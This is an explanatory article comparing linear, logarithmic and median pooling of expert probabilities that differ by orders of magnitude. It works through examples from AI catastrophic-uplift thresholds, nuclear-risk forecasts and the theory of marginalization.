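# Linear, logarithmic and median pooling of expert probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude

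## How do the three pooling rules work?

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for the same event into a single probability, using a formula called a pooling rule. Three such rules are the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the geometric mean of the odds, and the median. They give similar results when people roughly agree, but if one person's probability is a hundred times another's, the results can differ several-fold, and the choice of rule can determine what a government or a company does next.

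Experts could easily disagree by orders of magnitude about the chance of a disaster that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that someone uses an AI model to cause and could not have caused without it. The chance of such a catastrophe within a stated period is the model's catastrophic-uplift probability. As a made-up example, suppose five experts estimate this probability for the coming year at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%.

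### Why a divided panel needs one number

A company may have committed to withholding any model whose probability of catastrophic uplift exceeds a stated level, its action threshold. If five experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, the company still does not know whether to withhold the model. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) lists further reasons for wanting a single figure: to summarize a panel's views for a policymaker, to check the group's overall accuracy, or to decide whether a board is liable for harm that it collectively thought likely.

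The pooled figure need not be anyone's own belief. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes a consensus, which every group member adopts as their own opinion, from a compromise, which members adopt only when they speak or act for the group. An expert who gave 0.02% can therefore sign a report that gives a higher number without having changed their mind.

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss pools that return a range instead of a single probability, so a group whose members say 20% and 40% ends up with everything from 20% to 40%. For the five experts above, the range would run from 0.02% to 2%. This preserves the disagreement, but any threshold likely to be in dispute falls inside the range, so the company still can't tell whether the probability is above or below it.

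### Why the weights are hard to set

All three rules can give some experts more weight than others. The natural way to set the weights is by each expert's track record, but for rare catastrophes there is very little track record to use. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe catastrophic AI risk as a field with limited empirical precedent and note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from domain experts.

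The closest thing to a track record is a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with a proven forecasting record). Only 38 of its near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on those questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a partial exception for AI, where respondents underestimated progress and superforecasters did so most. Weights based on this record would depend on a few dozen questions about things like benchmark scores, which are very different from mass-casualty events.

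Waiting for more data is also a slow way to learn which expert is right. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99.98% if the annual risk is 0.02% and 98% if it is 2%, so it is only about 1.02 times as probable on the first view as on the second. Even if the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 35 such years in a row to favor the 0.02% expert by two to one, and about 870 to favor 0.02% over 0.1% by the same margin. One catastrophe would favor the 2% expert over the 0.02% expert by a hundred to one, but everyone hopes to avoid one. Equal weights are the usual fallback, and the calculations below use them unless otherwise noted.

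### Odds and log-odds

If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, which is 1/49, or "1 to 49". The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(1/49) = −3.89. Raising e to the power of the log-odds gives back the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability. Log-odds of −5.293 give odds of about 0.00503, and 0.00503/1.00503 is a probability of about 0.5%.

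A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and rarer events have negative log-odds. For very small probabilities, the odds and the probability are almost the same number, so the gap between two experts in log-odds depends almost entirely on the ratio of their probabilities. In probability, the gap between 0.5% and 2% is 1.5 percentage points, almost twenty times as wide as the 0.08-point gap between 0.02% and 0.1%. In log-odds, the gap between 0.02% and 0.1% is the larger of the two, at 1.61 compared with 1.40, because it is a fivefold difference and the other is fourfold.

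Besides convenience, a reason to work in log-odds is that they measure the strength of evidence, as Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive in someone who has it as in someone who does not. That factor of ten is the test's likelihood ratio. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999, which is a probability of about 1%. In log-odds, the same result adds ln 10, or about 2.30, whatever the starting point.

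### The three rules

The experts' probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and their weights are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Each weight is zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. If they are equal, each is 1/n.

**Linear pooling** takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate linear pooling with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the pool is 50%. If the third does not work directly on polio and so gets a weight of 1/5, against 2/5 for each of the others, the pool falls to 46%. Panel surveys often report linear pools without calling them that. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and published the panel means, including a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities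 would lead to catastrophic harm within five years. They caution that such means summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

**Logarithmic pooling** takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the log-odds. For a yes/no event:

ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the experts' odds, then converts the average back to odds. The result is a weighted geometric mean, which is the product of the experts' odds, each raised to the power of its weight. With n equally weighted experts, it is the nth root of the product of their odds. Philosophers often call the rule geometric pooling.

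Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then divides each mean by the sum of the means so that the results add up to 1. The name can lead people to miss the second step. The epidemiologists' probabilities that polio will be gone are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, with a geometric mean of 0.438. Their probabilities that it will not be gone are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, with a geometric mean of 0.458. The two means add up to 0.896, and dividing each by that sum gives pooled probabilities of 0.489 and 0.511.

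For a yes/no event, the odds of this rescaled probability always equal the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds. Let G be the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the event happens, and H the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that it does not. Rescaling gives G/(G+H) for the event and H/(G+H) against it, so the pooled odds are G/H. This ratio is the product of the experts' odds, pᵢ/(1−pᵢ), each raised to the power wᵢ, which is their weighted geometric mean. The epidemiologists' odds are 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.956, which converts to a probability of 0.956/1.956, again 0.489.

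With more than two outcomes, logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. In Neyman's example, one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool is 75%, 15% and 10%, while the linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

Logarithmic pooling also needs a restriction that the other two rules don't need. If an expert with any positive weight answers exactly 0%, the product is zero, and so is the pooled probability unless another such expert answers exactly 100%. In that case, the geometric means for both outcomes are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to 100%. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for experts who give every possibility a positive probability. Anyone pooling survey answers this way has to decide beforehand how to handle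 answers of 0%.

**Median pooling** puts the answers in order and takes the middle one. If the experts are weighted, it adds up the weights from the lowest answer and takes the answer at which the total passes one half. An extreme answer affects the result no more than a moderate one on the same side of the middle. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the median to keep outliers from distorting the first-round figures that go into the experts' discussion.

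Dietrich and List credit the linear pool to Stone's work of 1961, "or even Laplace". Stone considered a group that must decide together and agrees on how good or bad each outcome would be, but not on the probabilities. The origin of the logarithmic pool is less clear. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, the standard review of the field, traced it to an unpublished 1972 manuscript by Michael Bacharach, who credited Peter Hammond. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, reports that no copy of either man's text seems to survive, and that later authors wrongly cite a 1968 article by Winkler, which does not mention the rule.

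### The example panel, step by step

Here are the five invented experts on all three scales.

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 1 to 4,999 | −8.517 |
| B | 0.05% | 1 to 1,999 | −7.600 |
| C | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.907 |
| D | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.293 |
| E | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.892 |

For the linear pool, the probabilities add up to 2.67%, and a fifth of that is 0.534%.

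For the logarithmic pool, the five log-odds sum to −32.209, so their mean is −6.442. Raising e to that power gives odds of 0.001593, or about 1 to 628, and dividing the odds by 1.001593 gives a probability of about 0.159%. The longer method gives the same result. The geometric mean of the five probabilities is 0.1585%, the geometric mean of the five chances of no catastrophe is 99.463%, and dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 0.159%. Rescaling barely changes the result here because every probability is small. For the epidemiologists, whose answers were closer to 50%, it moved the result by five percentage points.

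The median is expert C's answer, 0.1%. Expert C's answer is still the median if the probabilities are converted to odds or log-odds, because the conversion doesn't change their order.

So the same panel yields 0.534% with the linear pool, 0.159% with the logarithmic pool and 0.1% with the median, and the highest figure is more than five times the lowest. Weighting the experts can change the order of these results. If expert E has a weight of 40% and the others have 15% each, the linear pool rises to 0.90% and the logarithmic pool to 0.30%. The median moves from C's answer to D's, 0.5%, which puts it above the logarithmic pool.

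### Panels with an even number of experts

The median is not uniquely defined when the number of experts is even. If expert C drops out, the panel has four members and two middle answers, 0.05% and 0.5%. The textbook convention is to take the midpoint, which is 0.275% on the probability scale but 0.158% on the log-odds scale. A panel could also choose the lower or the upper middle answer, which differ by a factor of ten.

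With only two experts, the median is the midpoint of their answers, which equals the linear pool if taken in probability and the logarithmic pool if taken in log-odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3% and their arithmetic mean about 25%, and either could be reported as the median. A panel that plans to report a median should therefore choose which midpoint to use before it sees the answers. For rare events, the log-odds midpoint has the advantage of differing from both answers by about the same factor, while the probability midpoint stays close to half the higher answer however small the lower one becomes.

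## How far apart can the three answers be?

The gap between the pooled figures depends on the ratio between the experts' answers. If the highest answer is no more than twice the lowest, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by about 6% at most. If two experts differ by a factor of 10,000, the arithmetic mean is fifty times the geometric mean. The formulas below are for rare events, where the logarithmic pool is close to the plain geometric mean of the probabilities.

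### Two experts

Suppose one expert gives a small probability p and another gives r times as much. Their arithmetic mean is p(1+r)/2. Their geometric mean is the square root of p × rp, which is p√r. Dividing the first by the second cancels p:

linear pool ÷ logarithmic pool ≈ (1+r)/(2√r)

The gap therefore depends on how much the experts disagree, not on how rare they think the event is. It is 101/20, or about 5, when r = 100, and 10,001/200, or about 50, when r = 10,000. When r is large, the gap is close to √r/2, so multiplying r by 100 makes it about ten times wider. As the lower answer falls, the geometric mean keeps falling, but the arithmetic mean stays near half the higher answer.

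The formula overstates the gap if one of the probabilities isn't small. For the pair of 0.1% and 50% in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, r is 500 and the formula gives 11, but the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%, a factor of 8 apart.

Disagreements about AI can be much wider than this. Reviewers of a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, gave overall probabilities of catastrophe from 0.00002% to over 77%. For those two figures alone, the linear pool is about 38% and the logarithmic pool about 0.08%. One commenter on *Reviews of is power seeking AI an existential risk* "guffawed" at the lowest figure. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, because anyone who spreads 100% over millions of possibilities has to give most of them very little.

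### Large panels

A convenient model for a large panel is that the answers are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Half the answers lie below e^μ, so e^μ is the median. It is also the geometric mean, which is e raised to the average of the logarithms. The arithmetic mean is e^(μ+σ²/2), which is higher than the other two by a factor of e^(σ²/2).

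The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If the middle 90% of the answers span a factor of 100, then 3.29σ = ln 100 = 4.605, which makes σ about 1.40 and the ratio about 2.7. If they span a factor of 10,000, σ doubles to 2.80, σ²/2 quadruples to 3.92, and the ratio is about 50.

| Factor between answers | Linear ÷ logarithmic, two experts | Linear ÷ logarithmic, large panel (middle 90% of answers) |
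|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |

At a factor of 100, the large panel has the smaller gap because most of its members are near the middle. Its gap catches up at a factor of 10,000 because the 5% of answers above the middle 90% come to dominate the arithmetic mean. At that spread, the highest 1% of answers account for about two thirds of the mean, and about 92% of the experts are below it. A panel of twenty drawn from such a population will usually include nobody from the top 1%, so its arithmetic mean will usually be well under fifty times its median and could jump if one more person joined.

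The lognormal model also allows probabilities above 100%. With a median of 0.1% and a spread of 10,000, it gives an arithmetic mean of about 5%, but most of that comes from these impossible values. If the log-odds follow the bell curve instead, every answer stays below 100% and the mean is about 2%, or twenty times the median. The fiftyfold gap between mean and median is roughly right only for much rarer events, with a median of around one in a million or less.

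### When the gap crosses an action threshold

The example panel's pooled probabilities were 0.534% (linear), 0.159% (logarithmic) and 0.1% (median). Suppose a company has promised to withhold a model if its probability of catastrophic uplift exceeds 0.3%. The company would withhold the model under linear pooling but release it under logarithmic or median pooling. If the threshold were 0.12%, the company would release the model only under median pooling.

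All three rules would lead to release if the threshold were above 0.534%, and to withholding if it were below 0.1%. The choice of rule changes the decision exactly when the threshold lies between the lowest and highest pooled values. A company can check this in a minute, and if the threshold lies outside that range, it doesn't need to decide which rule is best.

When every expert thinks an event less likely than not, the linear pool gives a higher probability than the logarithmic pool, unless the experts all agree, and so is the more cautious of the two. The curve that converts log-odds to probabilities bends upward below 50%, so averaging the experts' probabilities gives a higher figure than averaging their log-odds and then converting the result. The linear pool therefore exceeds any threshold that the logarithmic pool exceeds.

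The median can be above, between or below the linear and logarithmic pools. If three experts say 0.001%, 0.5% and 0.6%, the median is 0.5%, which is above both the linear pool (0.37%) and the logarithmic pool (0.07%). With an odd number of equally weighted experts, comparing the median with a threshold amounts to a majority vote, because the median exceeds the threshold only if more than half of the experts' estimates do. In the example panel, only D and E give estimates above 0.3%, so the vote is three to two against withholding the model.

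### How much one expert can change the result

Here is what happens to the pools when a single answer changes.

| Change to the example panel | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534% | 0.159% | 0.1% |
| A goes from 0.02% to 0.0002% | 0.530% | 0.063% | 0.1% |
| A goes from 0.02% to 0% | 0.530% | 0% | 0.1% |
| E goes from 2% to 20% | 4.13% | 0.26% | 0.1% |
| B mistypes 0.05% as 5% | 1.52% | 0.40% | 0.5% |

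**A linear pool with equal weights can never be lower than the highest answer divided by the number of experts.** Expert E's 2% therefore keeps the pool at or above 0.4%, which is over the 0.3% threshold even if the other four experts answer zero. An expert who wants to force action can do it alone by answering just over the threshold times the number of experts. That is 1.5% for a panel of five and 30% for a panel of a hundred, where the exaggeration would be easier to spot. A low answer can't move the pool nearly as far. Even if excellent evidence led Expert A to cut their answer from 0.02% to a hundredth of that, the pool would fall by less than 1% of its value.

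**In a logarithmic pool, a single answer of zero makes the result zero however large the panel is, as long as nobody answers 100%.** A change to a nonzero answer has less effect on a larger panel. If one of n equally weighted experts multiplies their odds by k, the pooled odds change by a factor of k^(1/n). Expert A's hundredfold cut therefore lowers the result by a factor of 100^(1/5), or about 2.5. On a panel of twenty, the same cut would lower it by a factor of only 1.26.

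A strategic expert can also move the pool with a less extreme answer. By answering 0.004% instead of 0.02%, A can bring the logarithmic pool below the 0.12% threshold, and few people would find that answer odd. To push the pool above 0.3%, E would have to answer about 33%, which would stand out on this panel. For rare events, it is easier to lower a logarithmic pool without attracting attention than to raise it.

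Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on how good the experts are. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* defends it for calibrated experts, meaning those whose 0.1% events happen 0.1% of the time. From such an expert, 0.1% is strong evidence against the event, while 50% from a colleague is no evidence either way. The paper also shows that if the experts aren't calibrated and the scoring rule has no limit to its penalties, one expert's extremely confident mistake can hurt the pool's score so much that even perfect forecasts in every later round can't make up for it. The philosopher Toby Ord separately objects that one very low estimate shouldn't be able to settle a very high-stakes decision.

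**In a median pool, it doesn't matter how far the other answers are from the middle one.** Experts A and B can lower their answers as far as they like, and D and E can raise theirs, without changing the result. Even if two of the five answers are nonsense, the median stays within the range of the other three. Exaggerating also doesn't help an expert who wants the pool to be as close as possible to their own view. A is already below the median, so going lower does nothing, and going above 0.1% would move the median further from A's view. The drawback is that the median also doesn't move if E discovers real evidence that the risk is 20%.

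Careless answers can also distort the median more than people might expect. Suppose B means 0.05% but types 0.05 into a form that expects a fraction, so the answer is recorded as 5%. The linear pool almost triples and the logarithmic pool rises about 2.5-fold, but the median rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, because B moves from the lower half of the panel to the upper half and D becomes the middle expert. On a small panel with wide gaps near the middle, an error that moves an answer across the median can distort the result more than an error at the extremes.

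### Trimming and flooring

Trimming limits the effect of extreme answers by removing a fixed number of the highest and lowest before taking a mean. Removing A and E from the example panel lowers the linear pool from 0.534% to 0.217%, so it no longer exceeds 0.3%, and lowers the logarithmic pool from 0.159% to 0.136%. Winsorizing, a gentler version, replaces each extreme answer with the nearest remaining one, which gives a linear pool of 0.24% and a logarithmic pool of 0.144%. Trimming everything except the middle answer gives the median.

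Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over one month. It removed the highest and lowest of its eight forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which gave 24 in a million. Including all eight forecasts gave 3.1 in a million. Trimming raised the estimate almost eightfold because the lowest forecast was much further from the rest than the highest one.

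Samotsvety's October 2022 update lists the individual forecasts, so the rules can be compared directly. Seven forecasters put the probability of a nuclear weapon hitting London that month at 1%, 0.1251%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.0144% and 0.000001%, so the highest was a million times the lowest.

| Rule | Probability of a nuclear strike on London in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20% |
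| Median | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean without the highest and lowest (Samotsvety's rule) | 0.066% |
| Geometric mean of all seven | 0.020% |

About 70% of the arithmetic mean comes from the forecaster who said 1%. The untrimmed geometric mean is low because another forecaster said 0.000001%, and removing only that forecast would raise it fivefold, to 0.10%.

The forecasts that Samotsvety dropped still affected its result, because they determined which others were kept. In its own example of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, dropping the lowest and highest leaves 1, 10 and 100, which have a geometric mean of 10. Without the 0.1, the rule would drop 1 and 1,000 instead, and the result would be 31.6.

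The case for trimming is mostly practical. Nuño Sempere, one of the group's forecasters, preferred the trimmed figure but found it hard to say why, and suggested that removing the highest and lowest forecasts filters out the least accurate ones. That may be right on average, but trimming also removes an extreme answer when it comes from the one person with good evidence. Fixing the number of removals before anyone sees the answers is safest, because then nobody can choose the number to suit the result.

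Flooring replaces every answer below some minimum with that minimum. Logarithmic pooling needs something like this if anyone is likely to answer 0%, but the choice of floor affects the result. If A answers 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0.139% with a floor of 0.01% and 0.055% with a floor of 0.0001%. A threshold of 0.12% lies between these results, so the company's decision would depend on the floor, a number that no expert gave. A better first step is to ask A what they meant, since an answer of 0% might mean anything from one in a thousand to one in a trillion.

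A high floor causes the opposite problem. Samotsvety noted in October 2022 that the forecasting platform Metaculus did not accept probabilities below 1%. On such a platform, four of the five example experts would have to answer 1% and the fifth would answer 2%. The pools would be 1.2%, 1.15% and 1%, all well above the 0.3% threshold. The rules would agree only because the experts could not enter their lower estimates. For a rare catastrophe, the floor should be far below both the threshold and any answer an expert has thought about.

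### Nuclear-war estimates with a narrower spread

The pooling rule matters much less when the estimates are closer together. Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) combined four estimates of the annual probability of any nuclear war. The historical record of one wartime use in 74 years gave 1.4%, two expert surveys gave 0.39% and 2.21%, and a group of superforecasters gave 0.40%.

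The highest of these estimates is less than six times the lowest. Rodriguez took their arithmetic mean, which is 1.1%. The logarithmic pool is 0.84%. The median is 0.90% if the midpoint of the two middle estimates is calculated on the probability scale, or 0.75% if it is calculated on the log-odds scale. Few plans for nuclear war would change because of a difference between 0.84% and 1.1%, but it would matter for a plan with a strict threshold of 1%.

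Rodriguez also combined three estimates of the probability of a war between the United States and Russia specifically: 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01%. The highest is ninety times the lowest. The arithmetic mean is 0.38%, the median is 0.24% and the logarithmic pool is 0.13%. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in a footnote that formal Bayesian updating would be a better way to combine such figures, and explained that Rodriguez used the simple average for lack of time.

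A nuclear expert who reviewed Samotsvety's March 2022 forecast estimated a risk about ten times higher. Samotsvety attributed a factor of about three to different assumptions about whether people could leave London in time, and a further factor of 1.5 to 3 to how the expert had aggregated Rodriguez's estimates.

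## What happens when a catastrophe is divided into kinds or steps?

Experts often estimate probabilities for the parts of a catastrophe as well as for the whole. The parts may be kinds, such as biological and cyber attacks, whose probabilities add up to the total, or steps, such as an attempt and its success, whose probabilities multiply. Pooling the estimates for each part and then combining them can give a very different result from pooling the totals, even if every expert gives the same total.

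### Kinds of catastrophe

Suppose two experts give probabilities for three outcomes: a biological catastrophe, a cyber catastrophe, or neither. To keep the arithmetic simple, the two kinds cannot both happen. One expert answers 9%, 1% and 90%, and the other answers 1%, 9% and 90%. They disagree about which kind is more likely but agree that the total probability of a catastrophe is 10%.

Linear pooling gives 5% for each of the two kinds of catastrophe and 90% for no catastrophe, so the total probability of catastrophe stays at 10%. Logarithmic pooling starts from the geometric means, which are 3%, 3% and 90% and add up to 96%. Dividing each by 96% gives 3.125%, 3.125% and 93.75%, so the total probability of catastrophe falls to 6.25%. If the experts had estimated only the probability that any catastrophe would happen, their logarithmic pool would have been 10%.

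The logarithmic pool therefore violates marginalization, the condition that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result. As Dietrich and List explain, Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that marginalization is equivalent to eventwise independence, the condition that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Under eventwise independence, the pooled probability of a catastrophe can depend on the two answers of 10%, but not on how each expert divides the 10% between the two kinds.

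Unanimity requires the pooled probability to match the experts' whenever they all give the same one. Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish two versions. Global unanimity applies only when the experts agree about every event. Logarithmic pooling satisfies it, because the geometric mean of identical numbers is that number. Local unanimity applies to any single event on which the experts agree, and logarithmic pooling can violate it. Here, it raises the probability of no catastrophe from an agreed 90% to 93.75%.

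How far the total falls depends on how differently the experts divide it. Suppose both give a total of q. One assigns shares s₁ and s₂ of it to the two kinds, and the other assigns t₁ and t₂. The geometric means for the two kinds then add up to qB, where

B = √(s₁t₁) + √(s₂t₂)

If one expert divides the catastrophe 90% to 10% between two kinds and another divides it 10% to 90%, B is 0.6, which reduces 10% to 6% before rescaling. B is 1 if the experts' shares match and lower otherwise. Dividing a catastrophe into kinds therefore never raises its logarithmically pooled probability, as long as "no catastrophe" remains a single outcome.

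The effect is small if the experts' shares are similar. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both put the chance of rain at 50%, but one thinks light rain twice as likely as heavy rain and the other thinks the reverse. Their logarithmic pool for rain is 48.5%.

The effect is much larger when experts differ by orders of magnitude. For example, five specialists might each study a different kind of catastrophe, and each give 2% to their own kind and 0.01% to each of the other four. All five would then put the total at 2.04%, but logarithmic pooling over the kinds gives 0.147%. The pooled total is below the earlier example's 0.3% threshold for withholding a model, even though every specialist's total is well above it.

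Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 100%. Suppose a third expert joins the original pair and answers 1%, 1% and 98%.

| Rule | Biological | Cyber | None | Two kinds added together | Any catastrophe, pooled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.67% | 3.67% | 92.67% | 7.33% | 7.33% |
| Logarithmic | 2.15% | 2.15% | 95.70% | 4.30% | 5.94% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 90% | 2% | 10% |

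The medians for the two kinds add up to 2%, although the median for any catastrophe is 10%. With the median for no catastrophe included, the sum is 92%, and rescaling all three medians to sum to 100% raises the total for the two kinds only to 2.2%. For the five specialists, the medians for the five kinds add up to 0.05%, about a fortieth of the total that all five give. A survey that publishes only a median for each kind can make a panel look far less worried than any of its members.

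### Why only linear pooling always adds up

János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, under fairly general conditions, linear pooling is the only rule that avoids these problems. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule returns coherent probabilities whatever coherent probabilities the experts hold. If the rule also satisfies eventwise independence and global unanimity, it is a linear pool, and each expert's weight is the same for every event. Dietrich and List note that instead of unanimity, the original papers used the slightly different condition that the pool gives an event a probability of zero if every expert does.

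A pooling rule can satisfy eventwise independence and still change probabilities on which all the experts agree. For example, it could add 90% of the experts' mean to 10% of some fixed set of probabilities that no expert holds.

The proof relies on additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Let the outcomes be A, B and C. Eventwise independence means that for each event there is some function D that turns the experts' probabilities for that event into the pooled one. If x is the list of the experts' probabilities for A, and y is their list for B, additivity requires

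D<sub>A or B</sub>(x + y) = D<sub>A</sub>(x) + D<sub>B</sub>(y)

If every expert gives B a probability of zero, unanimity makes the last term zero, so D<sub>A or B</sub>(x) = D<sub>A</sub>(x). Setting x to zero instead gives D<sub>A or B</sub>(y) = D<sub>B</sub>(y). The three functions are therefore the same, and

D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

It follows that D is a sum of contributions, one from each expert. Doubling an expert's probability doubles their contribution, and dividing it by three divides their contribution by three. Contributions are never negative, so a higher probability never makes a smaller contribution. Each contribution must therefore be a fixed weight times the expert's probability. If all the experts answer 100%, the pool must be 100%, so the weights add up to 1.

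This argument works only if a third outcome, C, can take up whatever probability A and B leave over. With only two outcomes, each expert's probability for B is one minus their probability for A, so an expert who sets one to zero must set the other to 1. Additivity then requires only that the pooled probabilities for A and B sum to 1. Logarithmic pooling ensures this by rescaling. The median of an odd panel does too, because subtracting every answer from 1 reverses their order but leaves the same expert in the middle. Marginalization therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the three rules on a single yes/no question.

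The theorem also rules out giving experts extra weight in their own fields. Dietrich and List call such weights plausible but show that they can break additivity. Suppose the expert who answered 9% for biology is a biologist and the one who answered 9% for cyber is a security researcher, and each gets a 90% weight in their own field. The pooled probability is then 8.2% for each of the two fields. The pooled probability of no catastrophe is 90%, because both experts gave that figure, so the three probabilities add up to 106.4%.

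The theorem also assumes that the panel needs a probability for every combination of outcomes. Dietrich and List (2013) point out in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* that real committees usually don't. A committee might want the probabilities of a blizzard and of an interest-rate increase without caring about the probability of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". For many such limited sets of questions, nonlinear rules can satisfy the same kinds of conditions.

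If biological and cyber catastrophes could both happen, a panel could consistently report a median of 1% for each. Adding a median of 10% for "either" would make the medians inconsistent, because the chance of either can't exceed the sum of the two, which is 2%.

### Lindley's objection

Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a panel consider one event at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing an event's pooled probability by adding other questions to the list. With logarithmic pooling, someone who wanted a lower figure from the five specialists could get 0.147% instead of 2.04% by asking about each kind of catastrophe separately.

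The statistician Dennis Lindley nevertheless rejected marginalization. He advocated that a decision maker treat the experts' probabilities as evidence and update on them with Bayes' rule. Pennock and Wellman call this "supra Bayesian" pooling in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013). Under this approach, the experts' probabilities for the separate kinds are additional evidence, so learning them may reasonably change the total.

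Suppose each of the original two experts has found good evidence of a threat in their own field and knows little about the other's. A decision maker might then trust each expert on their own field and put the total near 9% + 9%, or 18%. If instead each has good evidence that the other's worry is groundless, and only a vague suspicion about their own field, the total might be close to 1% + 1%, or 2%. A decision maker who sees only two answers of 10% can't distinguish these cases.

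Dietrich and List similarly object that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should arguably depend on what the experts think about snow and about wind. Elkin and Pettigrew defend eventwise independence by arguing that the pooled probability for a coin flip should not depend on anyone's views about global temperatures. These examples are compatible because opinions about snow are relevant to "snow or wind", while opinions about global temperatures are irrelevant to a coin flip. Opinions about biological attacks are relevant to the total risk of catastrophe, so Lindley's objection applies here.

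It does little to support logarithmic pooling, though, which can only lower the experts' agreed total when someone divides the catastrophe into kinds, even if the experts' evidence justifies raising that total to 18%. Lindley's approach can raise or lower the total, but the decision maker must say how likely the experts would be to give each possible combination of answers under each outcome. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is almost no data for that.

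### Mennen and Sevilla on the A, B, C example

Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) gives a simple example of the same problem. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen. The first expert gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the second 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third 25%, 25% and 50%. Pooling the three experts' odds for A alone gives 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5%, so the pooled probabilities add up to 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome one third.

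A commenter replied that the obvious remedy is to rescale the three figures so that they sum to 100%. Mennen objected that A's probability would then depend on which other questions the panel asked. With rescaling, asking about B and C can raise A's logarithmic pool but never lower it. Before hearing the extra answers, anyone who knew this would expect the pool to rise, and a well-behaved probability should already include any predictable rise.

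Jaime Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (2021) instead attributes the problem to reducing three outcomes, A, B and C, to "A" and "not A". The strength of evidence for A against "not A" depends on how likely B and C were relative to each other beforehand. A commenter gives the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and that comes up heads. If someone had thought it equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the probability that it is fair falls from one half to one third, but if they had thought it equally likely to be fair or two-tailed, the same result raises that probability from one half to one.

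Sevilla finds it unsurprising that merging outcomes changes the results of logarithmic pooling, because the method combines log-odds, which measure the strength of evidence. Sevilla suggests working at the right level of detail but finds no general way to identify it.

Mennen concluded that the inconsistency in the A, B, C example comes entirely from the experts' different views of what happens if A does not occur. The formula for B supports this, since the factor is 1 and the two calculations match when the experts divide "not A" in the same proportions. Mennen rejected another possible explanation, that logarithmic pooling implicitly assumes all the listed outcomes start out equally likely, so that changing the list changes the assumption. If that were true, pooling two experts' distributions for a continuous quantity would also give inconsistent results after a change of scale, and Mennen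 showed that it does not.

Mennen has the stronger case on whether panels should worry. Sevilla's paradox is about updates, but experts report the beliefs they hold after updating, and any one expert's probabilities for B and C can be added. Sevilla also notes in the post that beliefs and updates need different kinds of summary. The paradox helps explain why logarithmic pooling depends on the list of outcomes, but a panel that uses the rule still has to choose a list.

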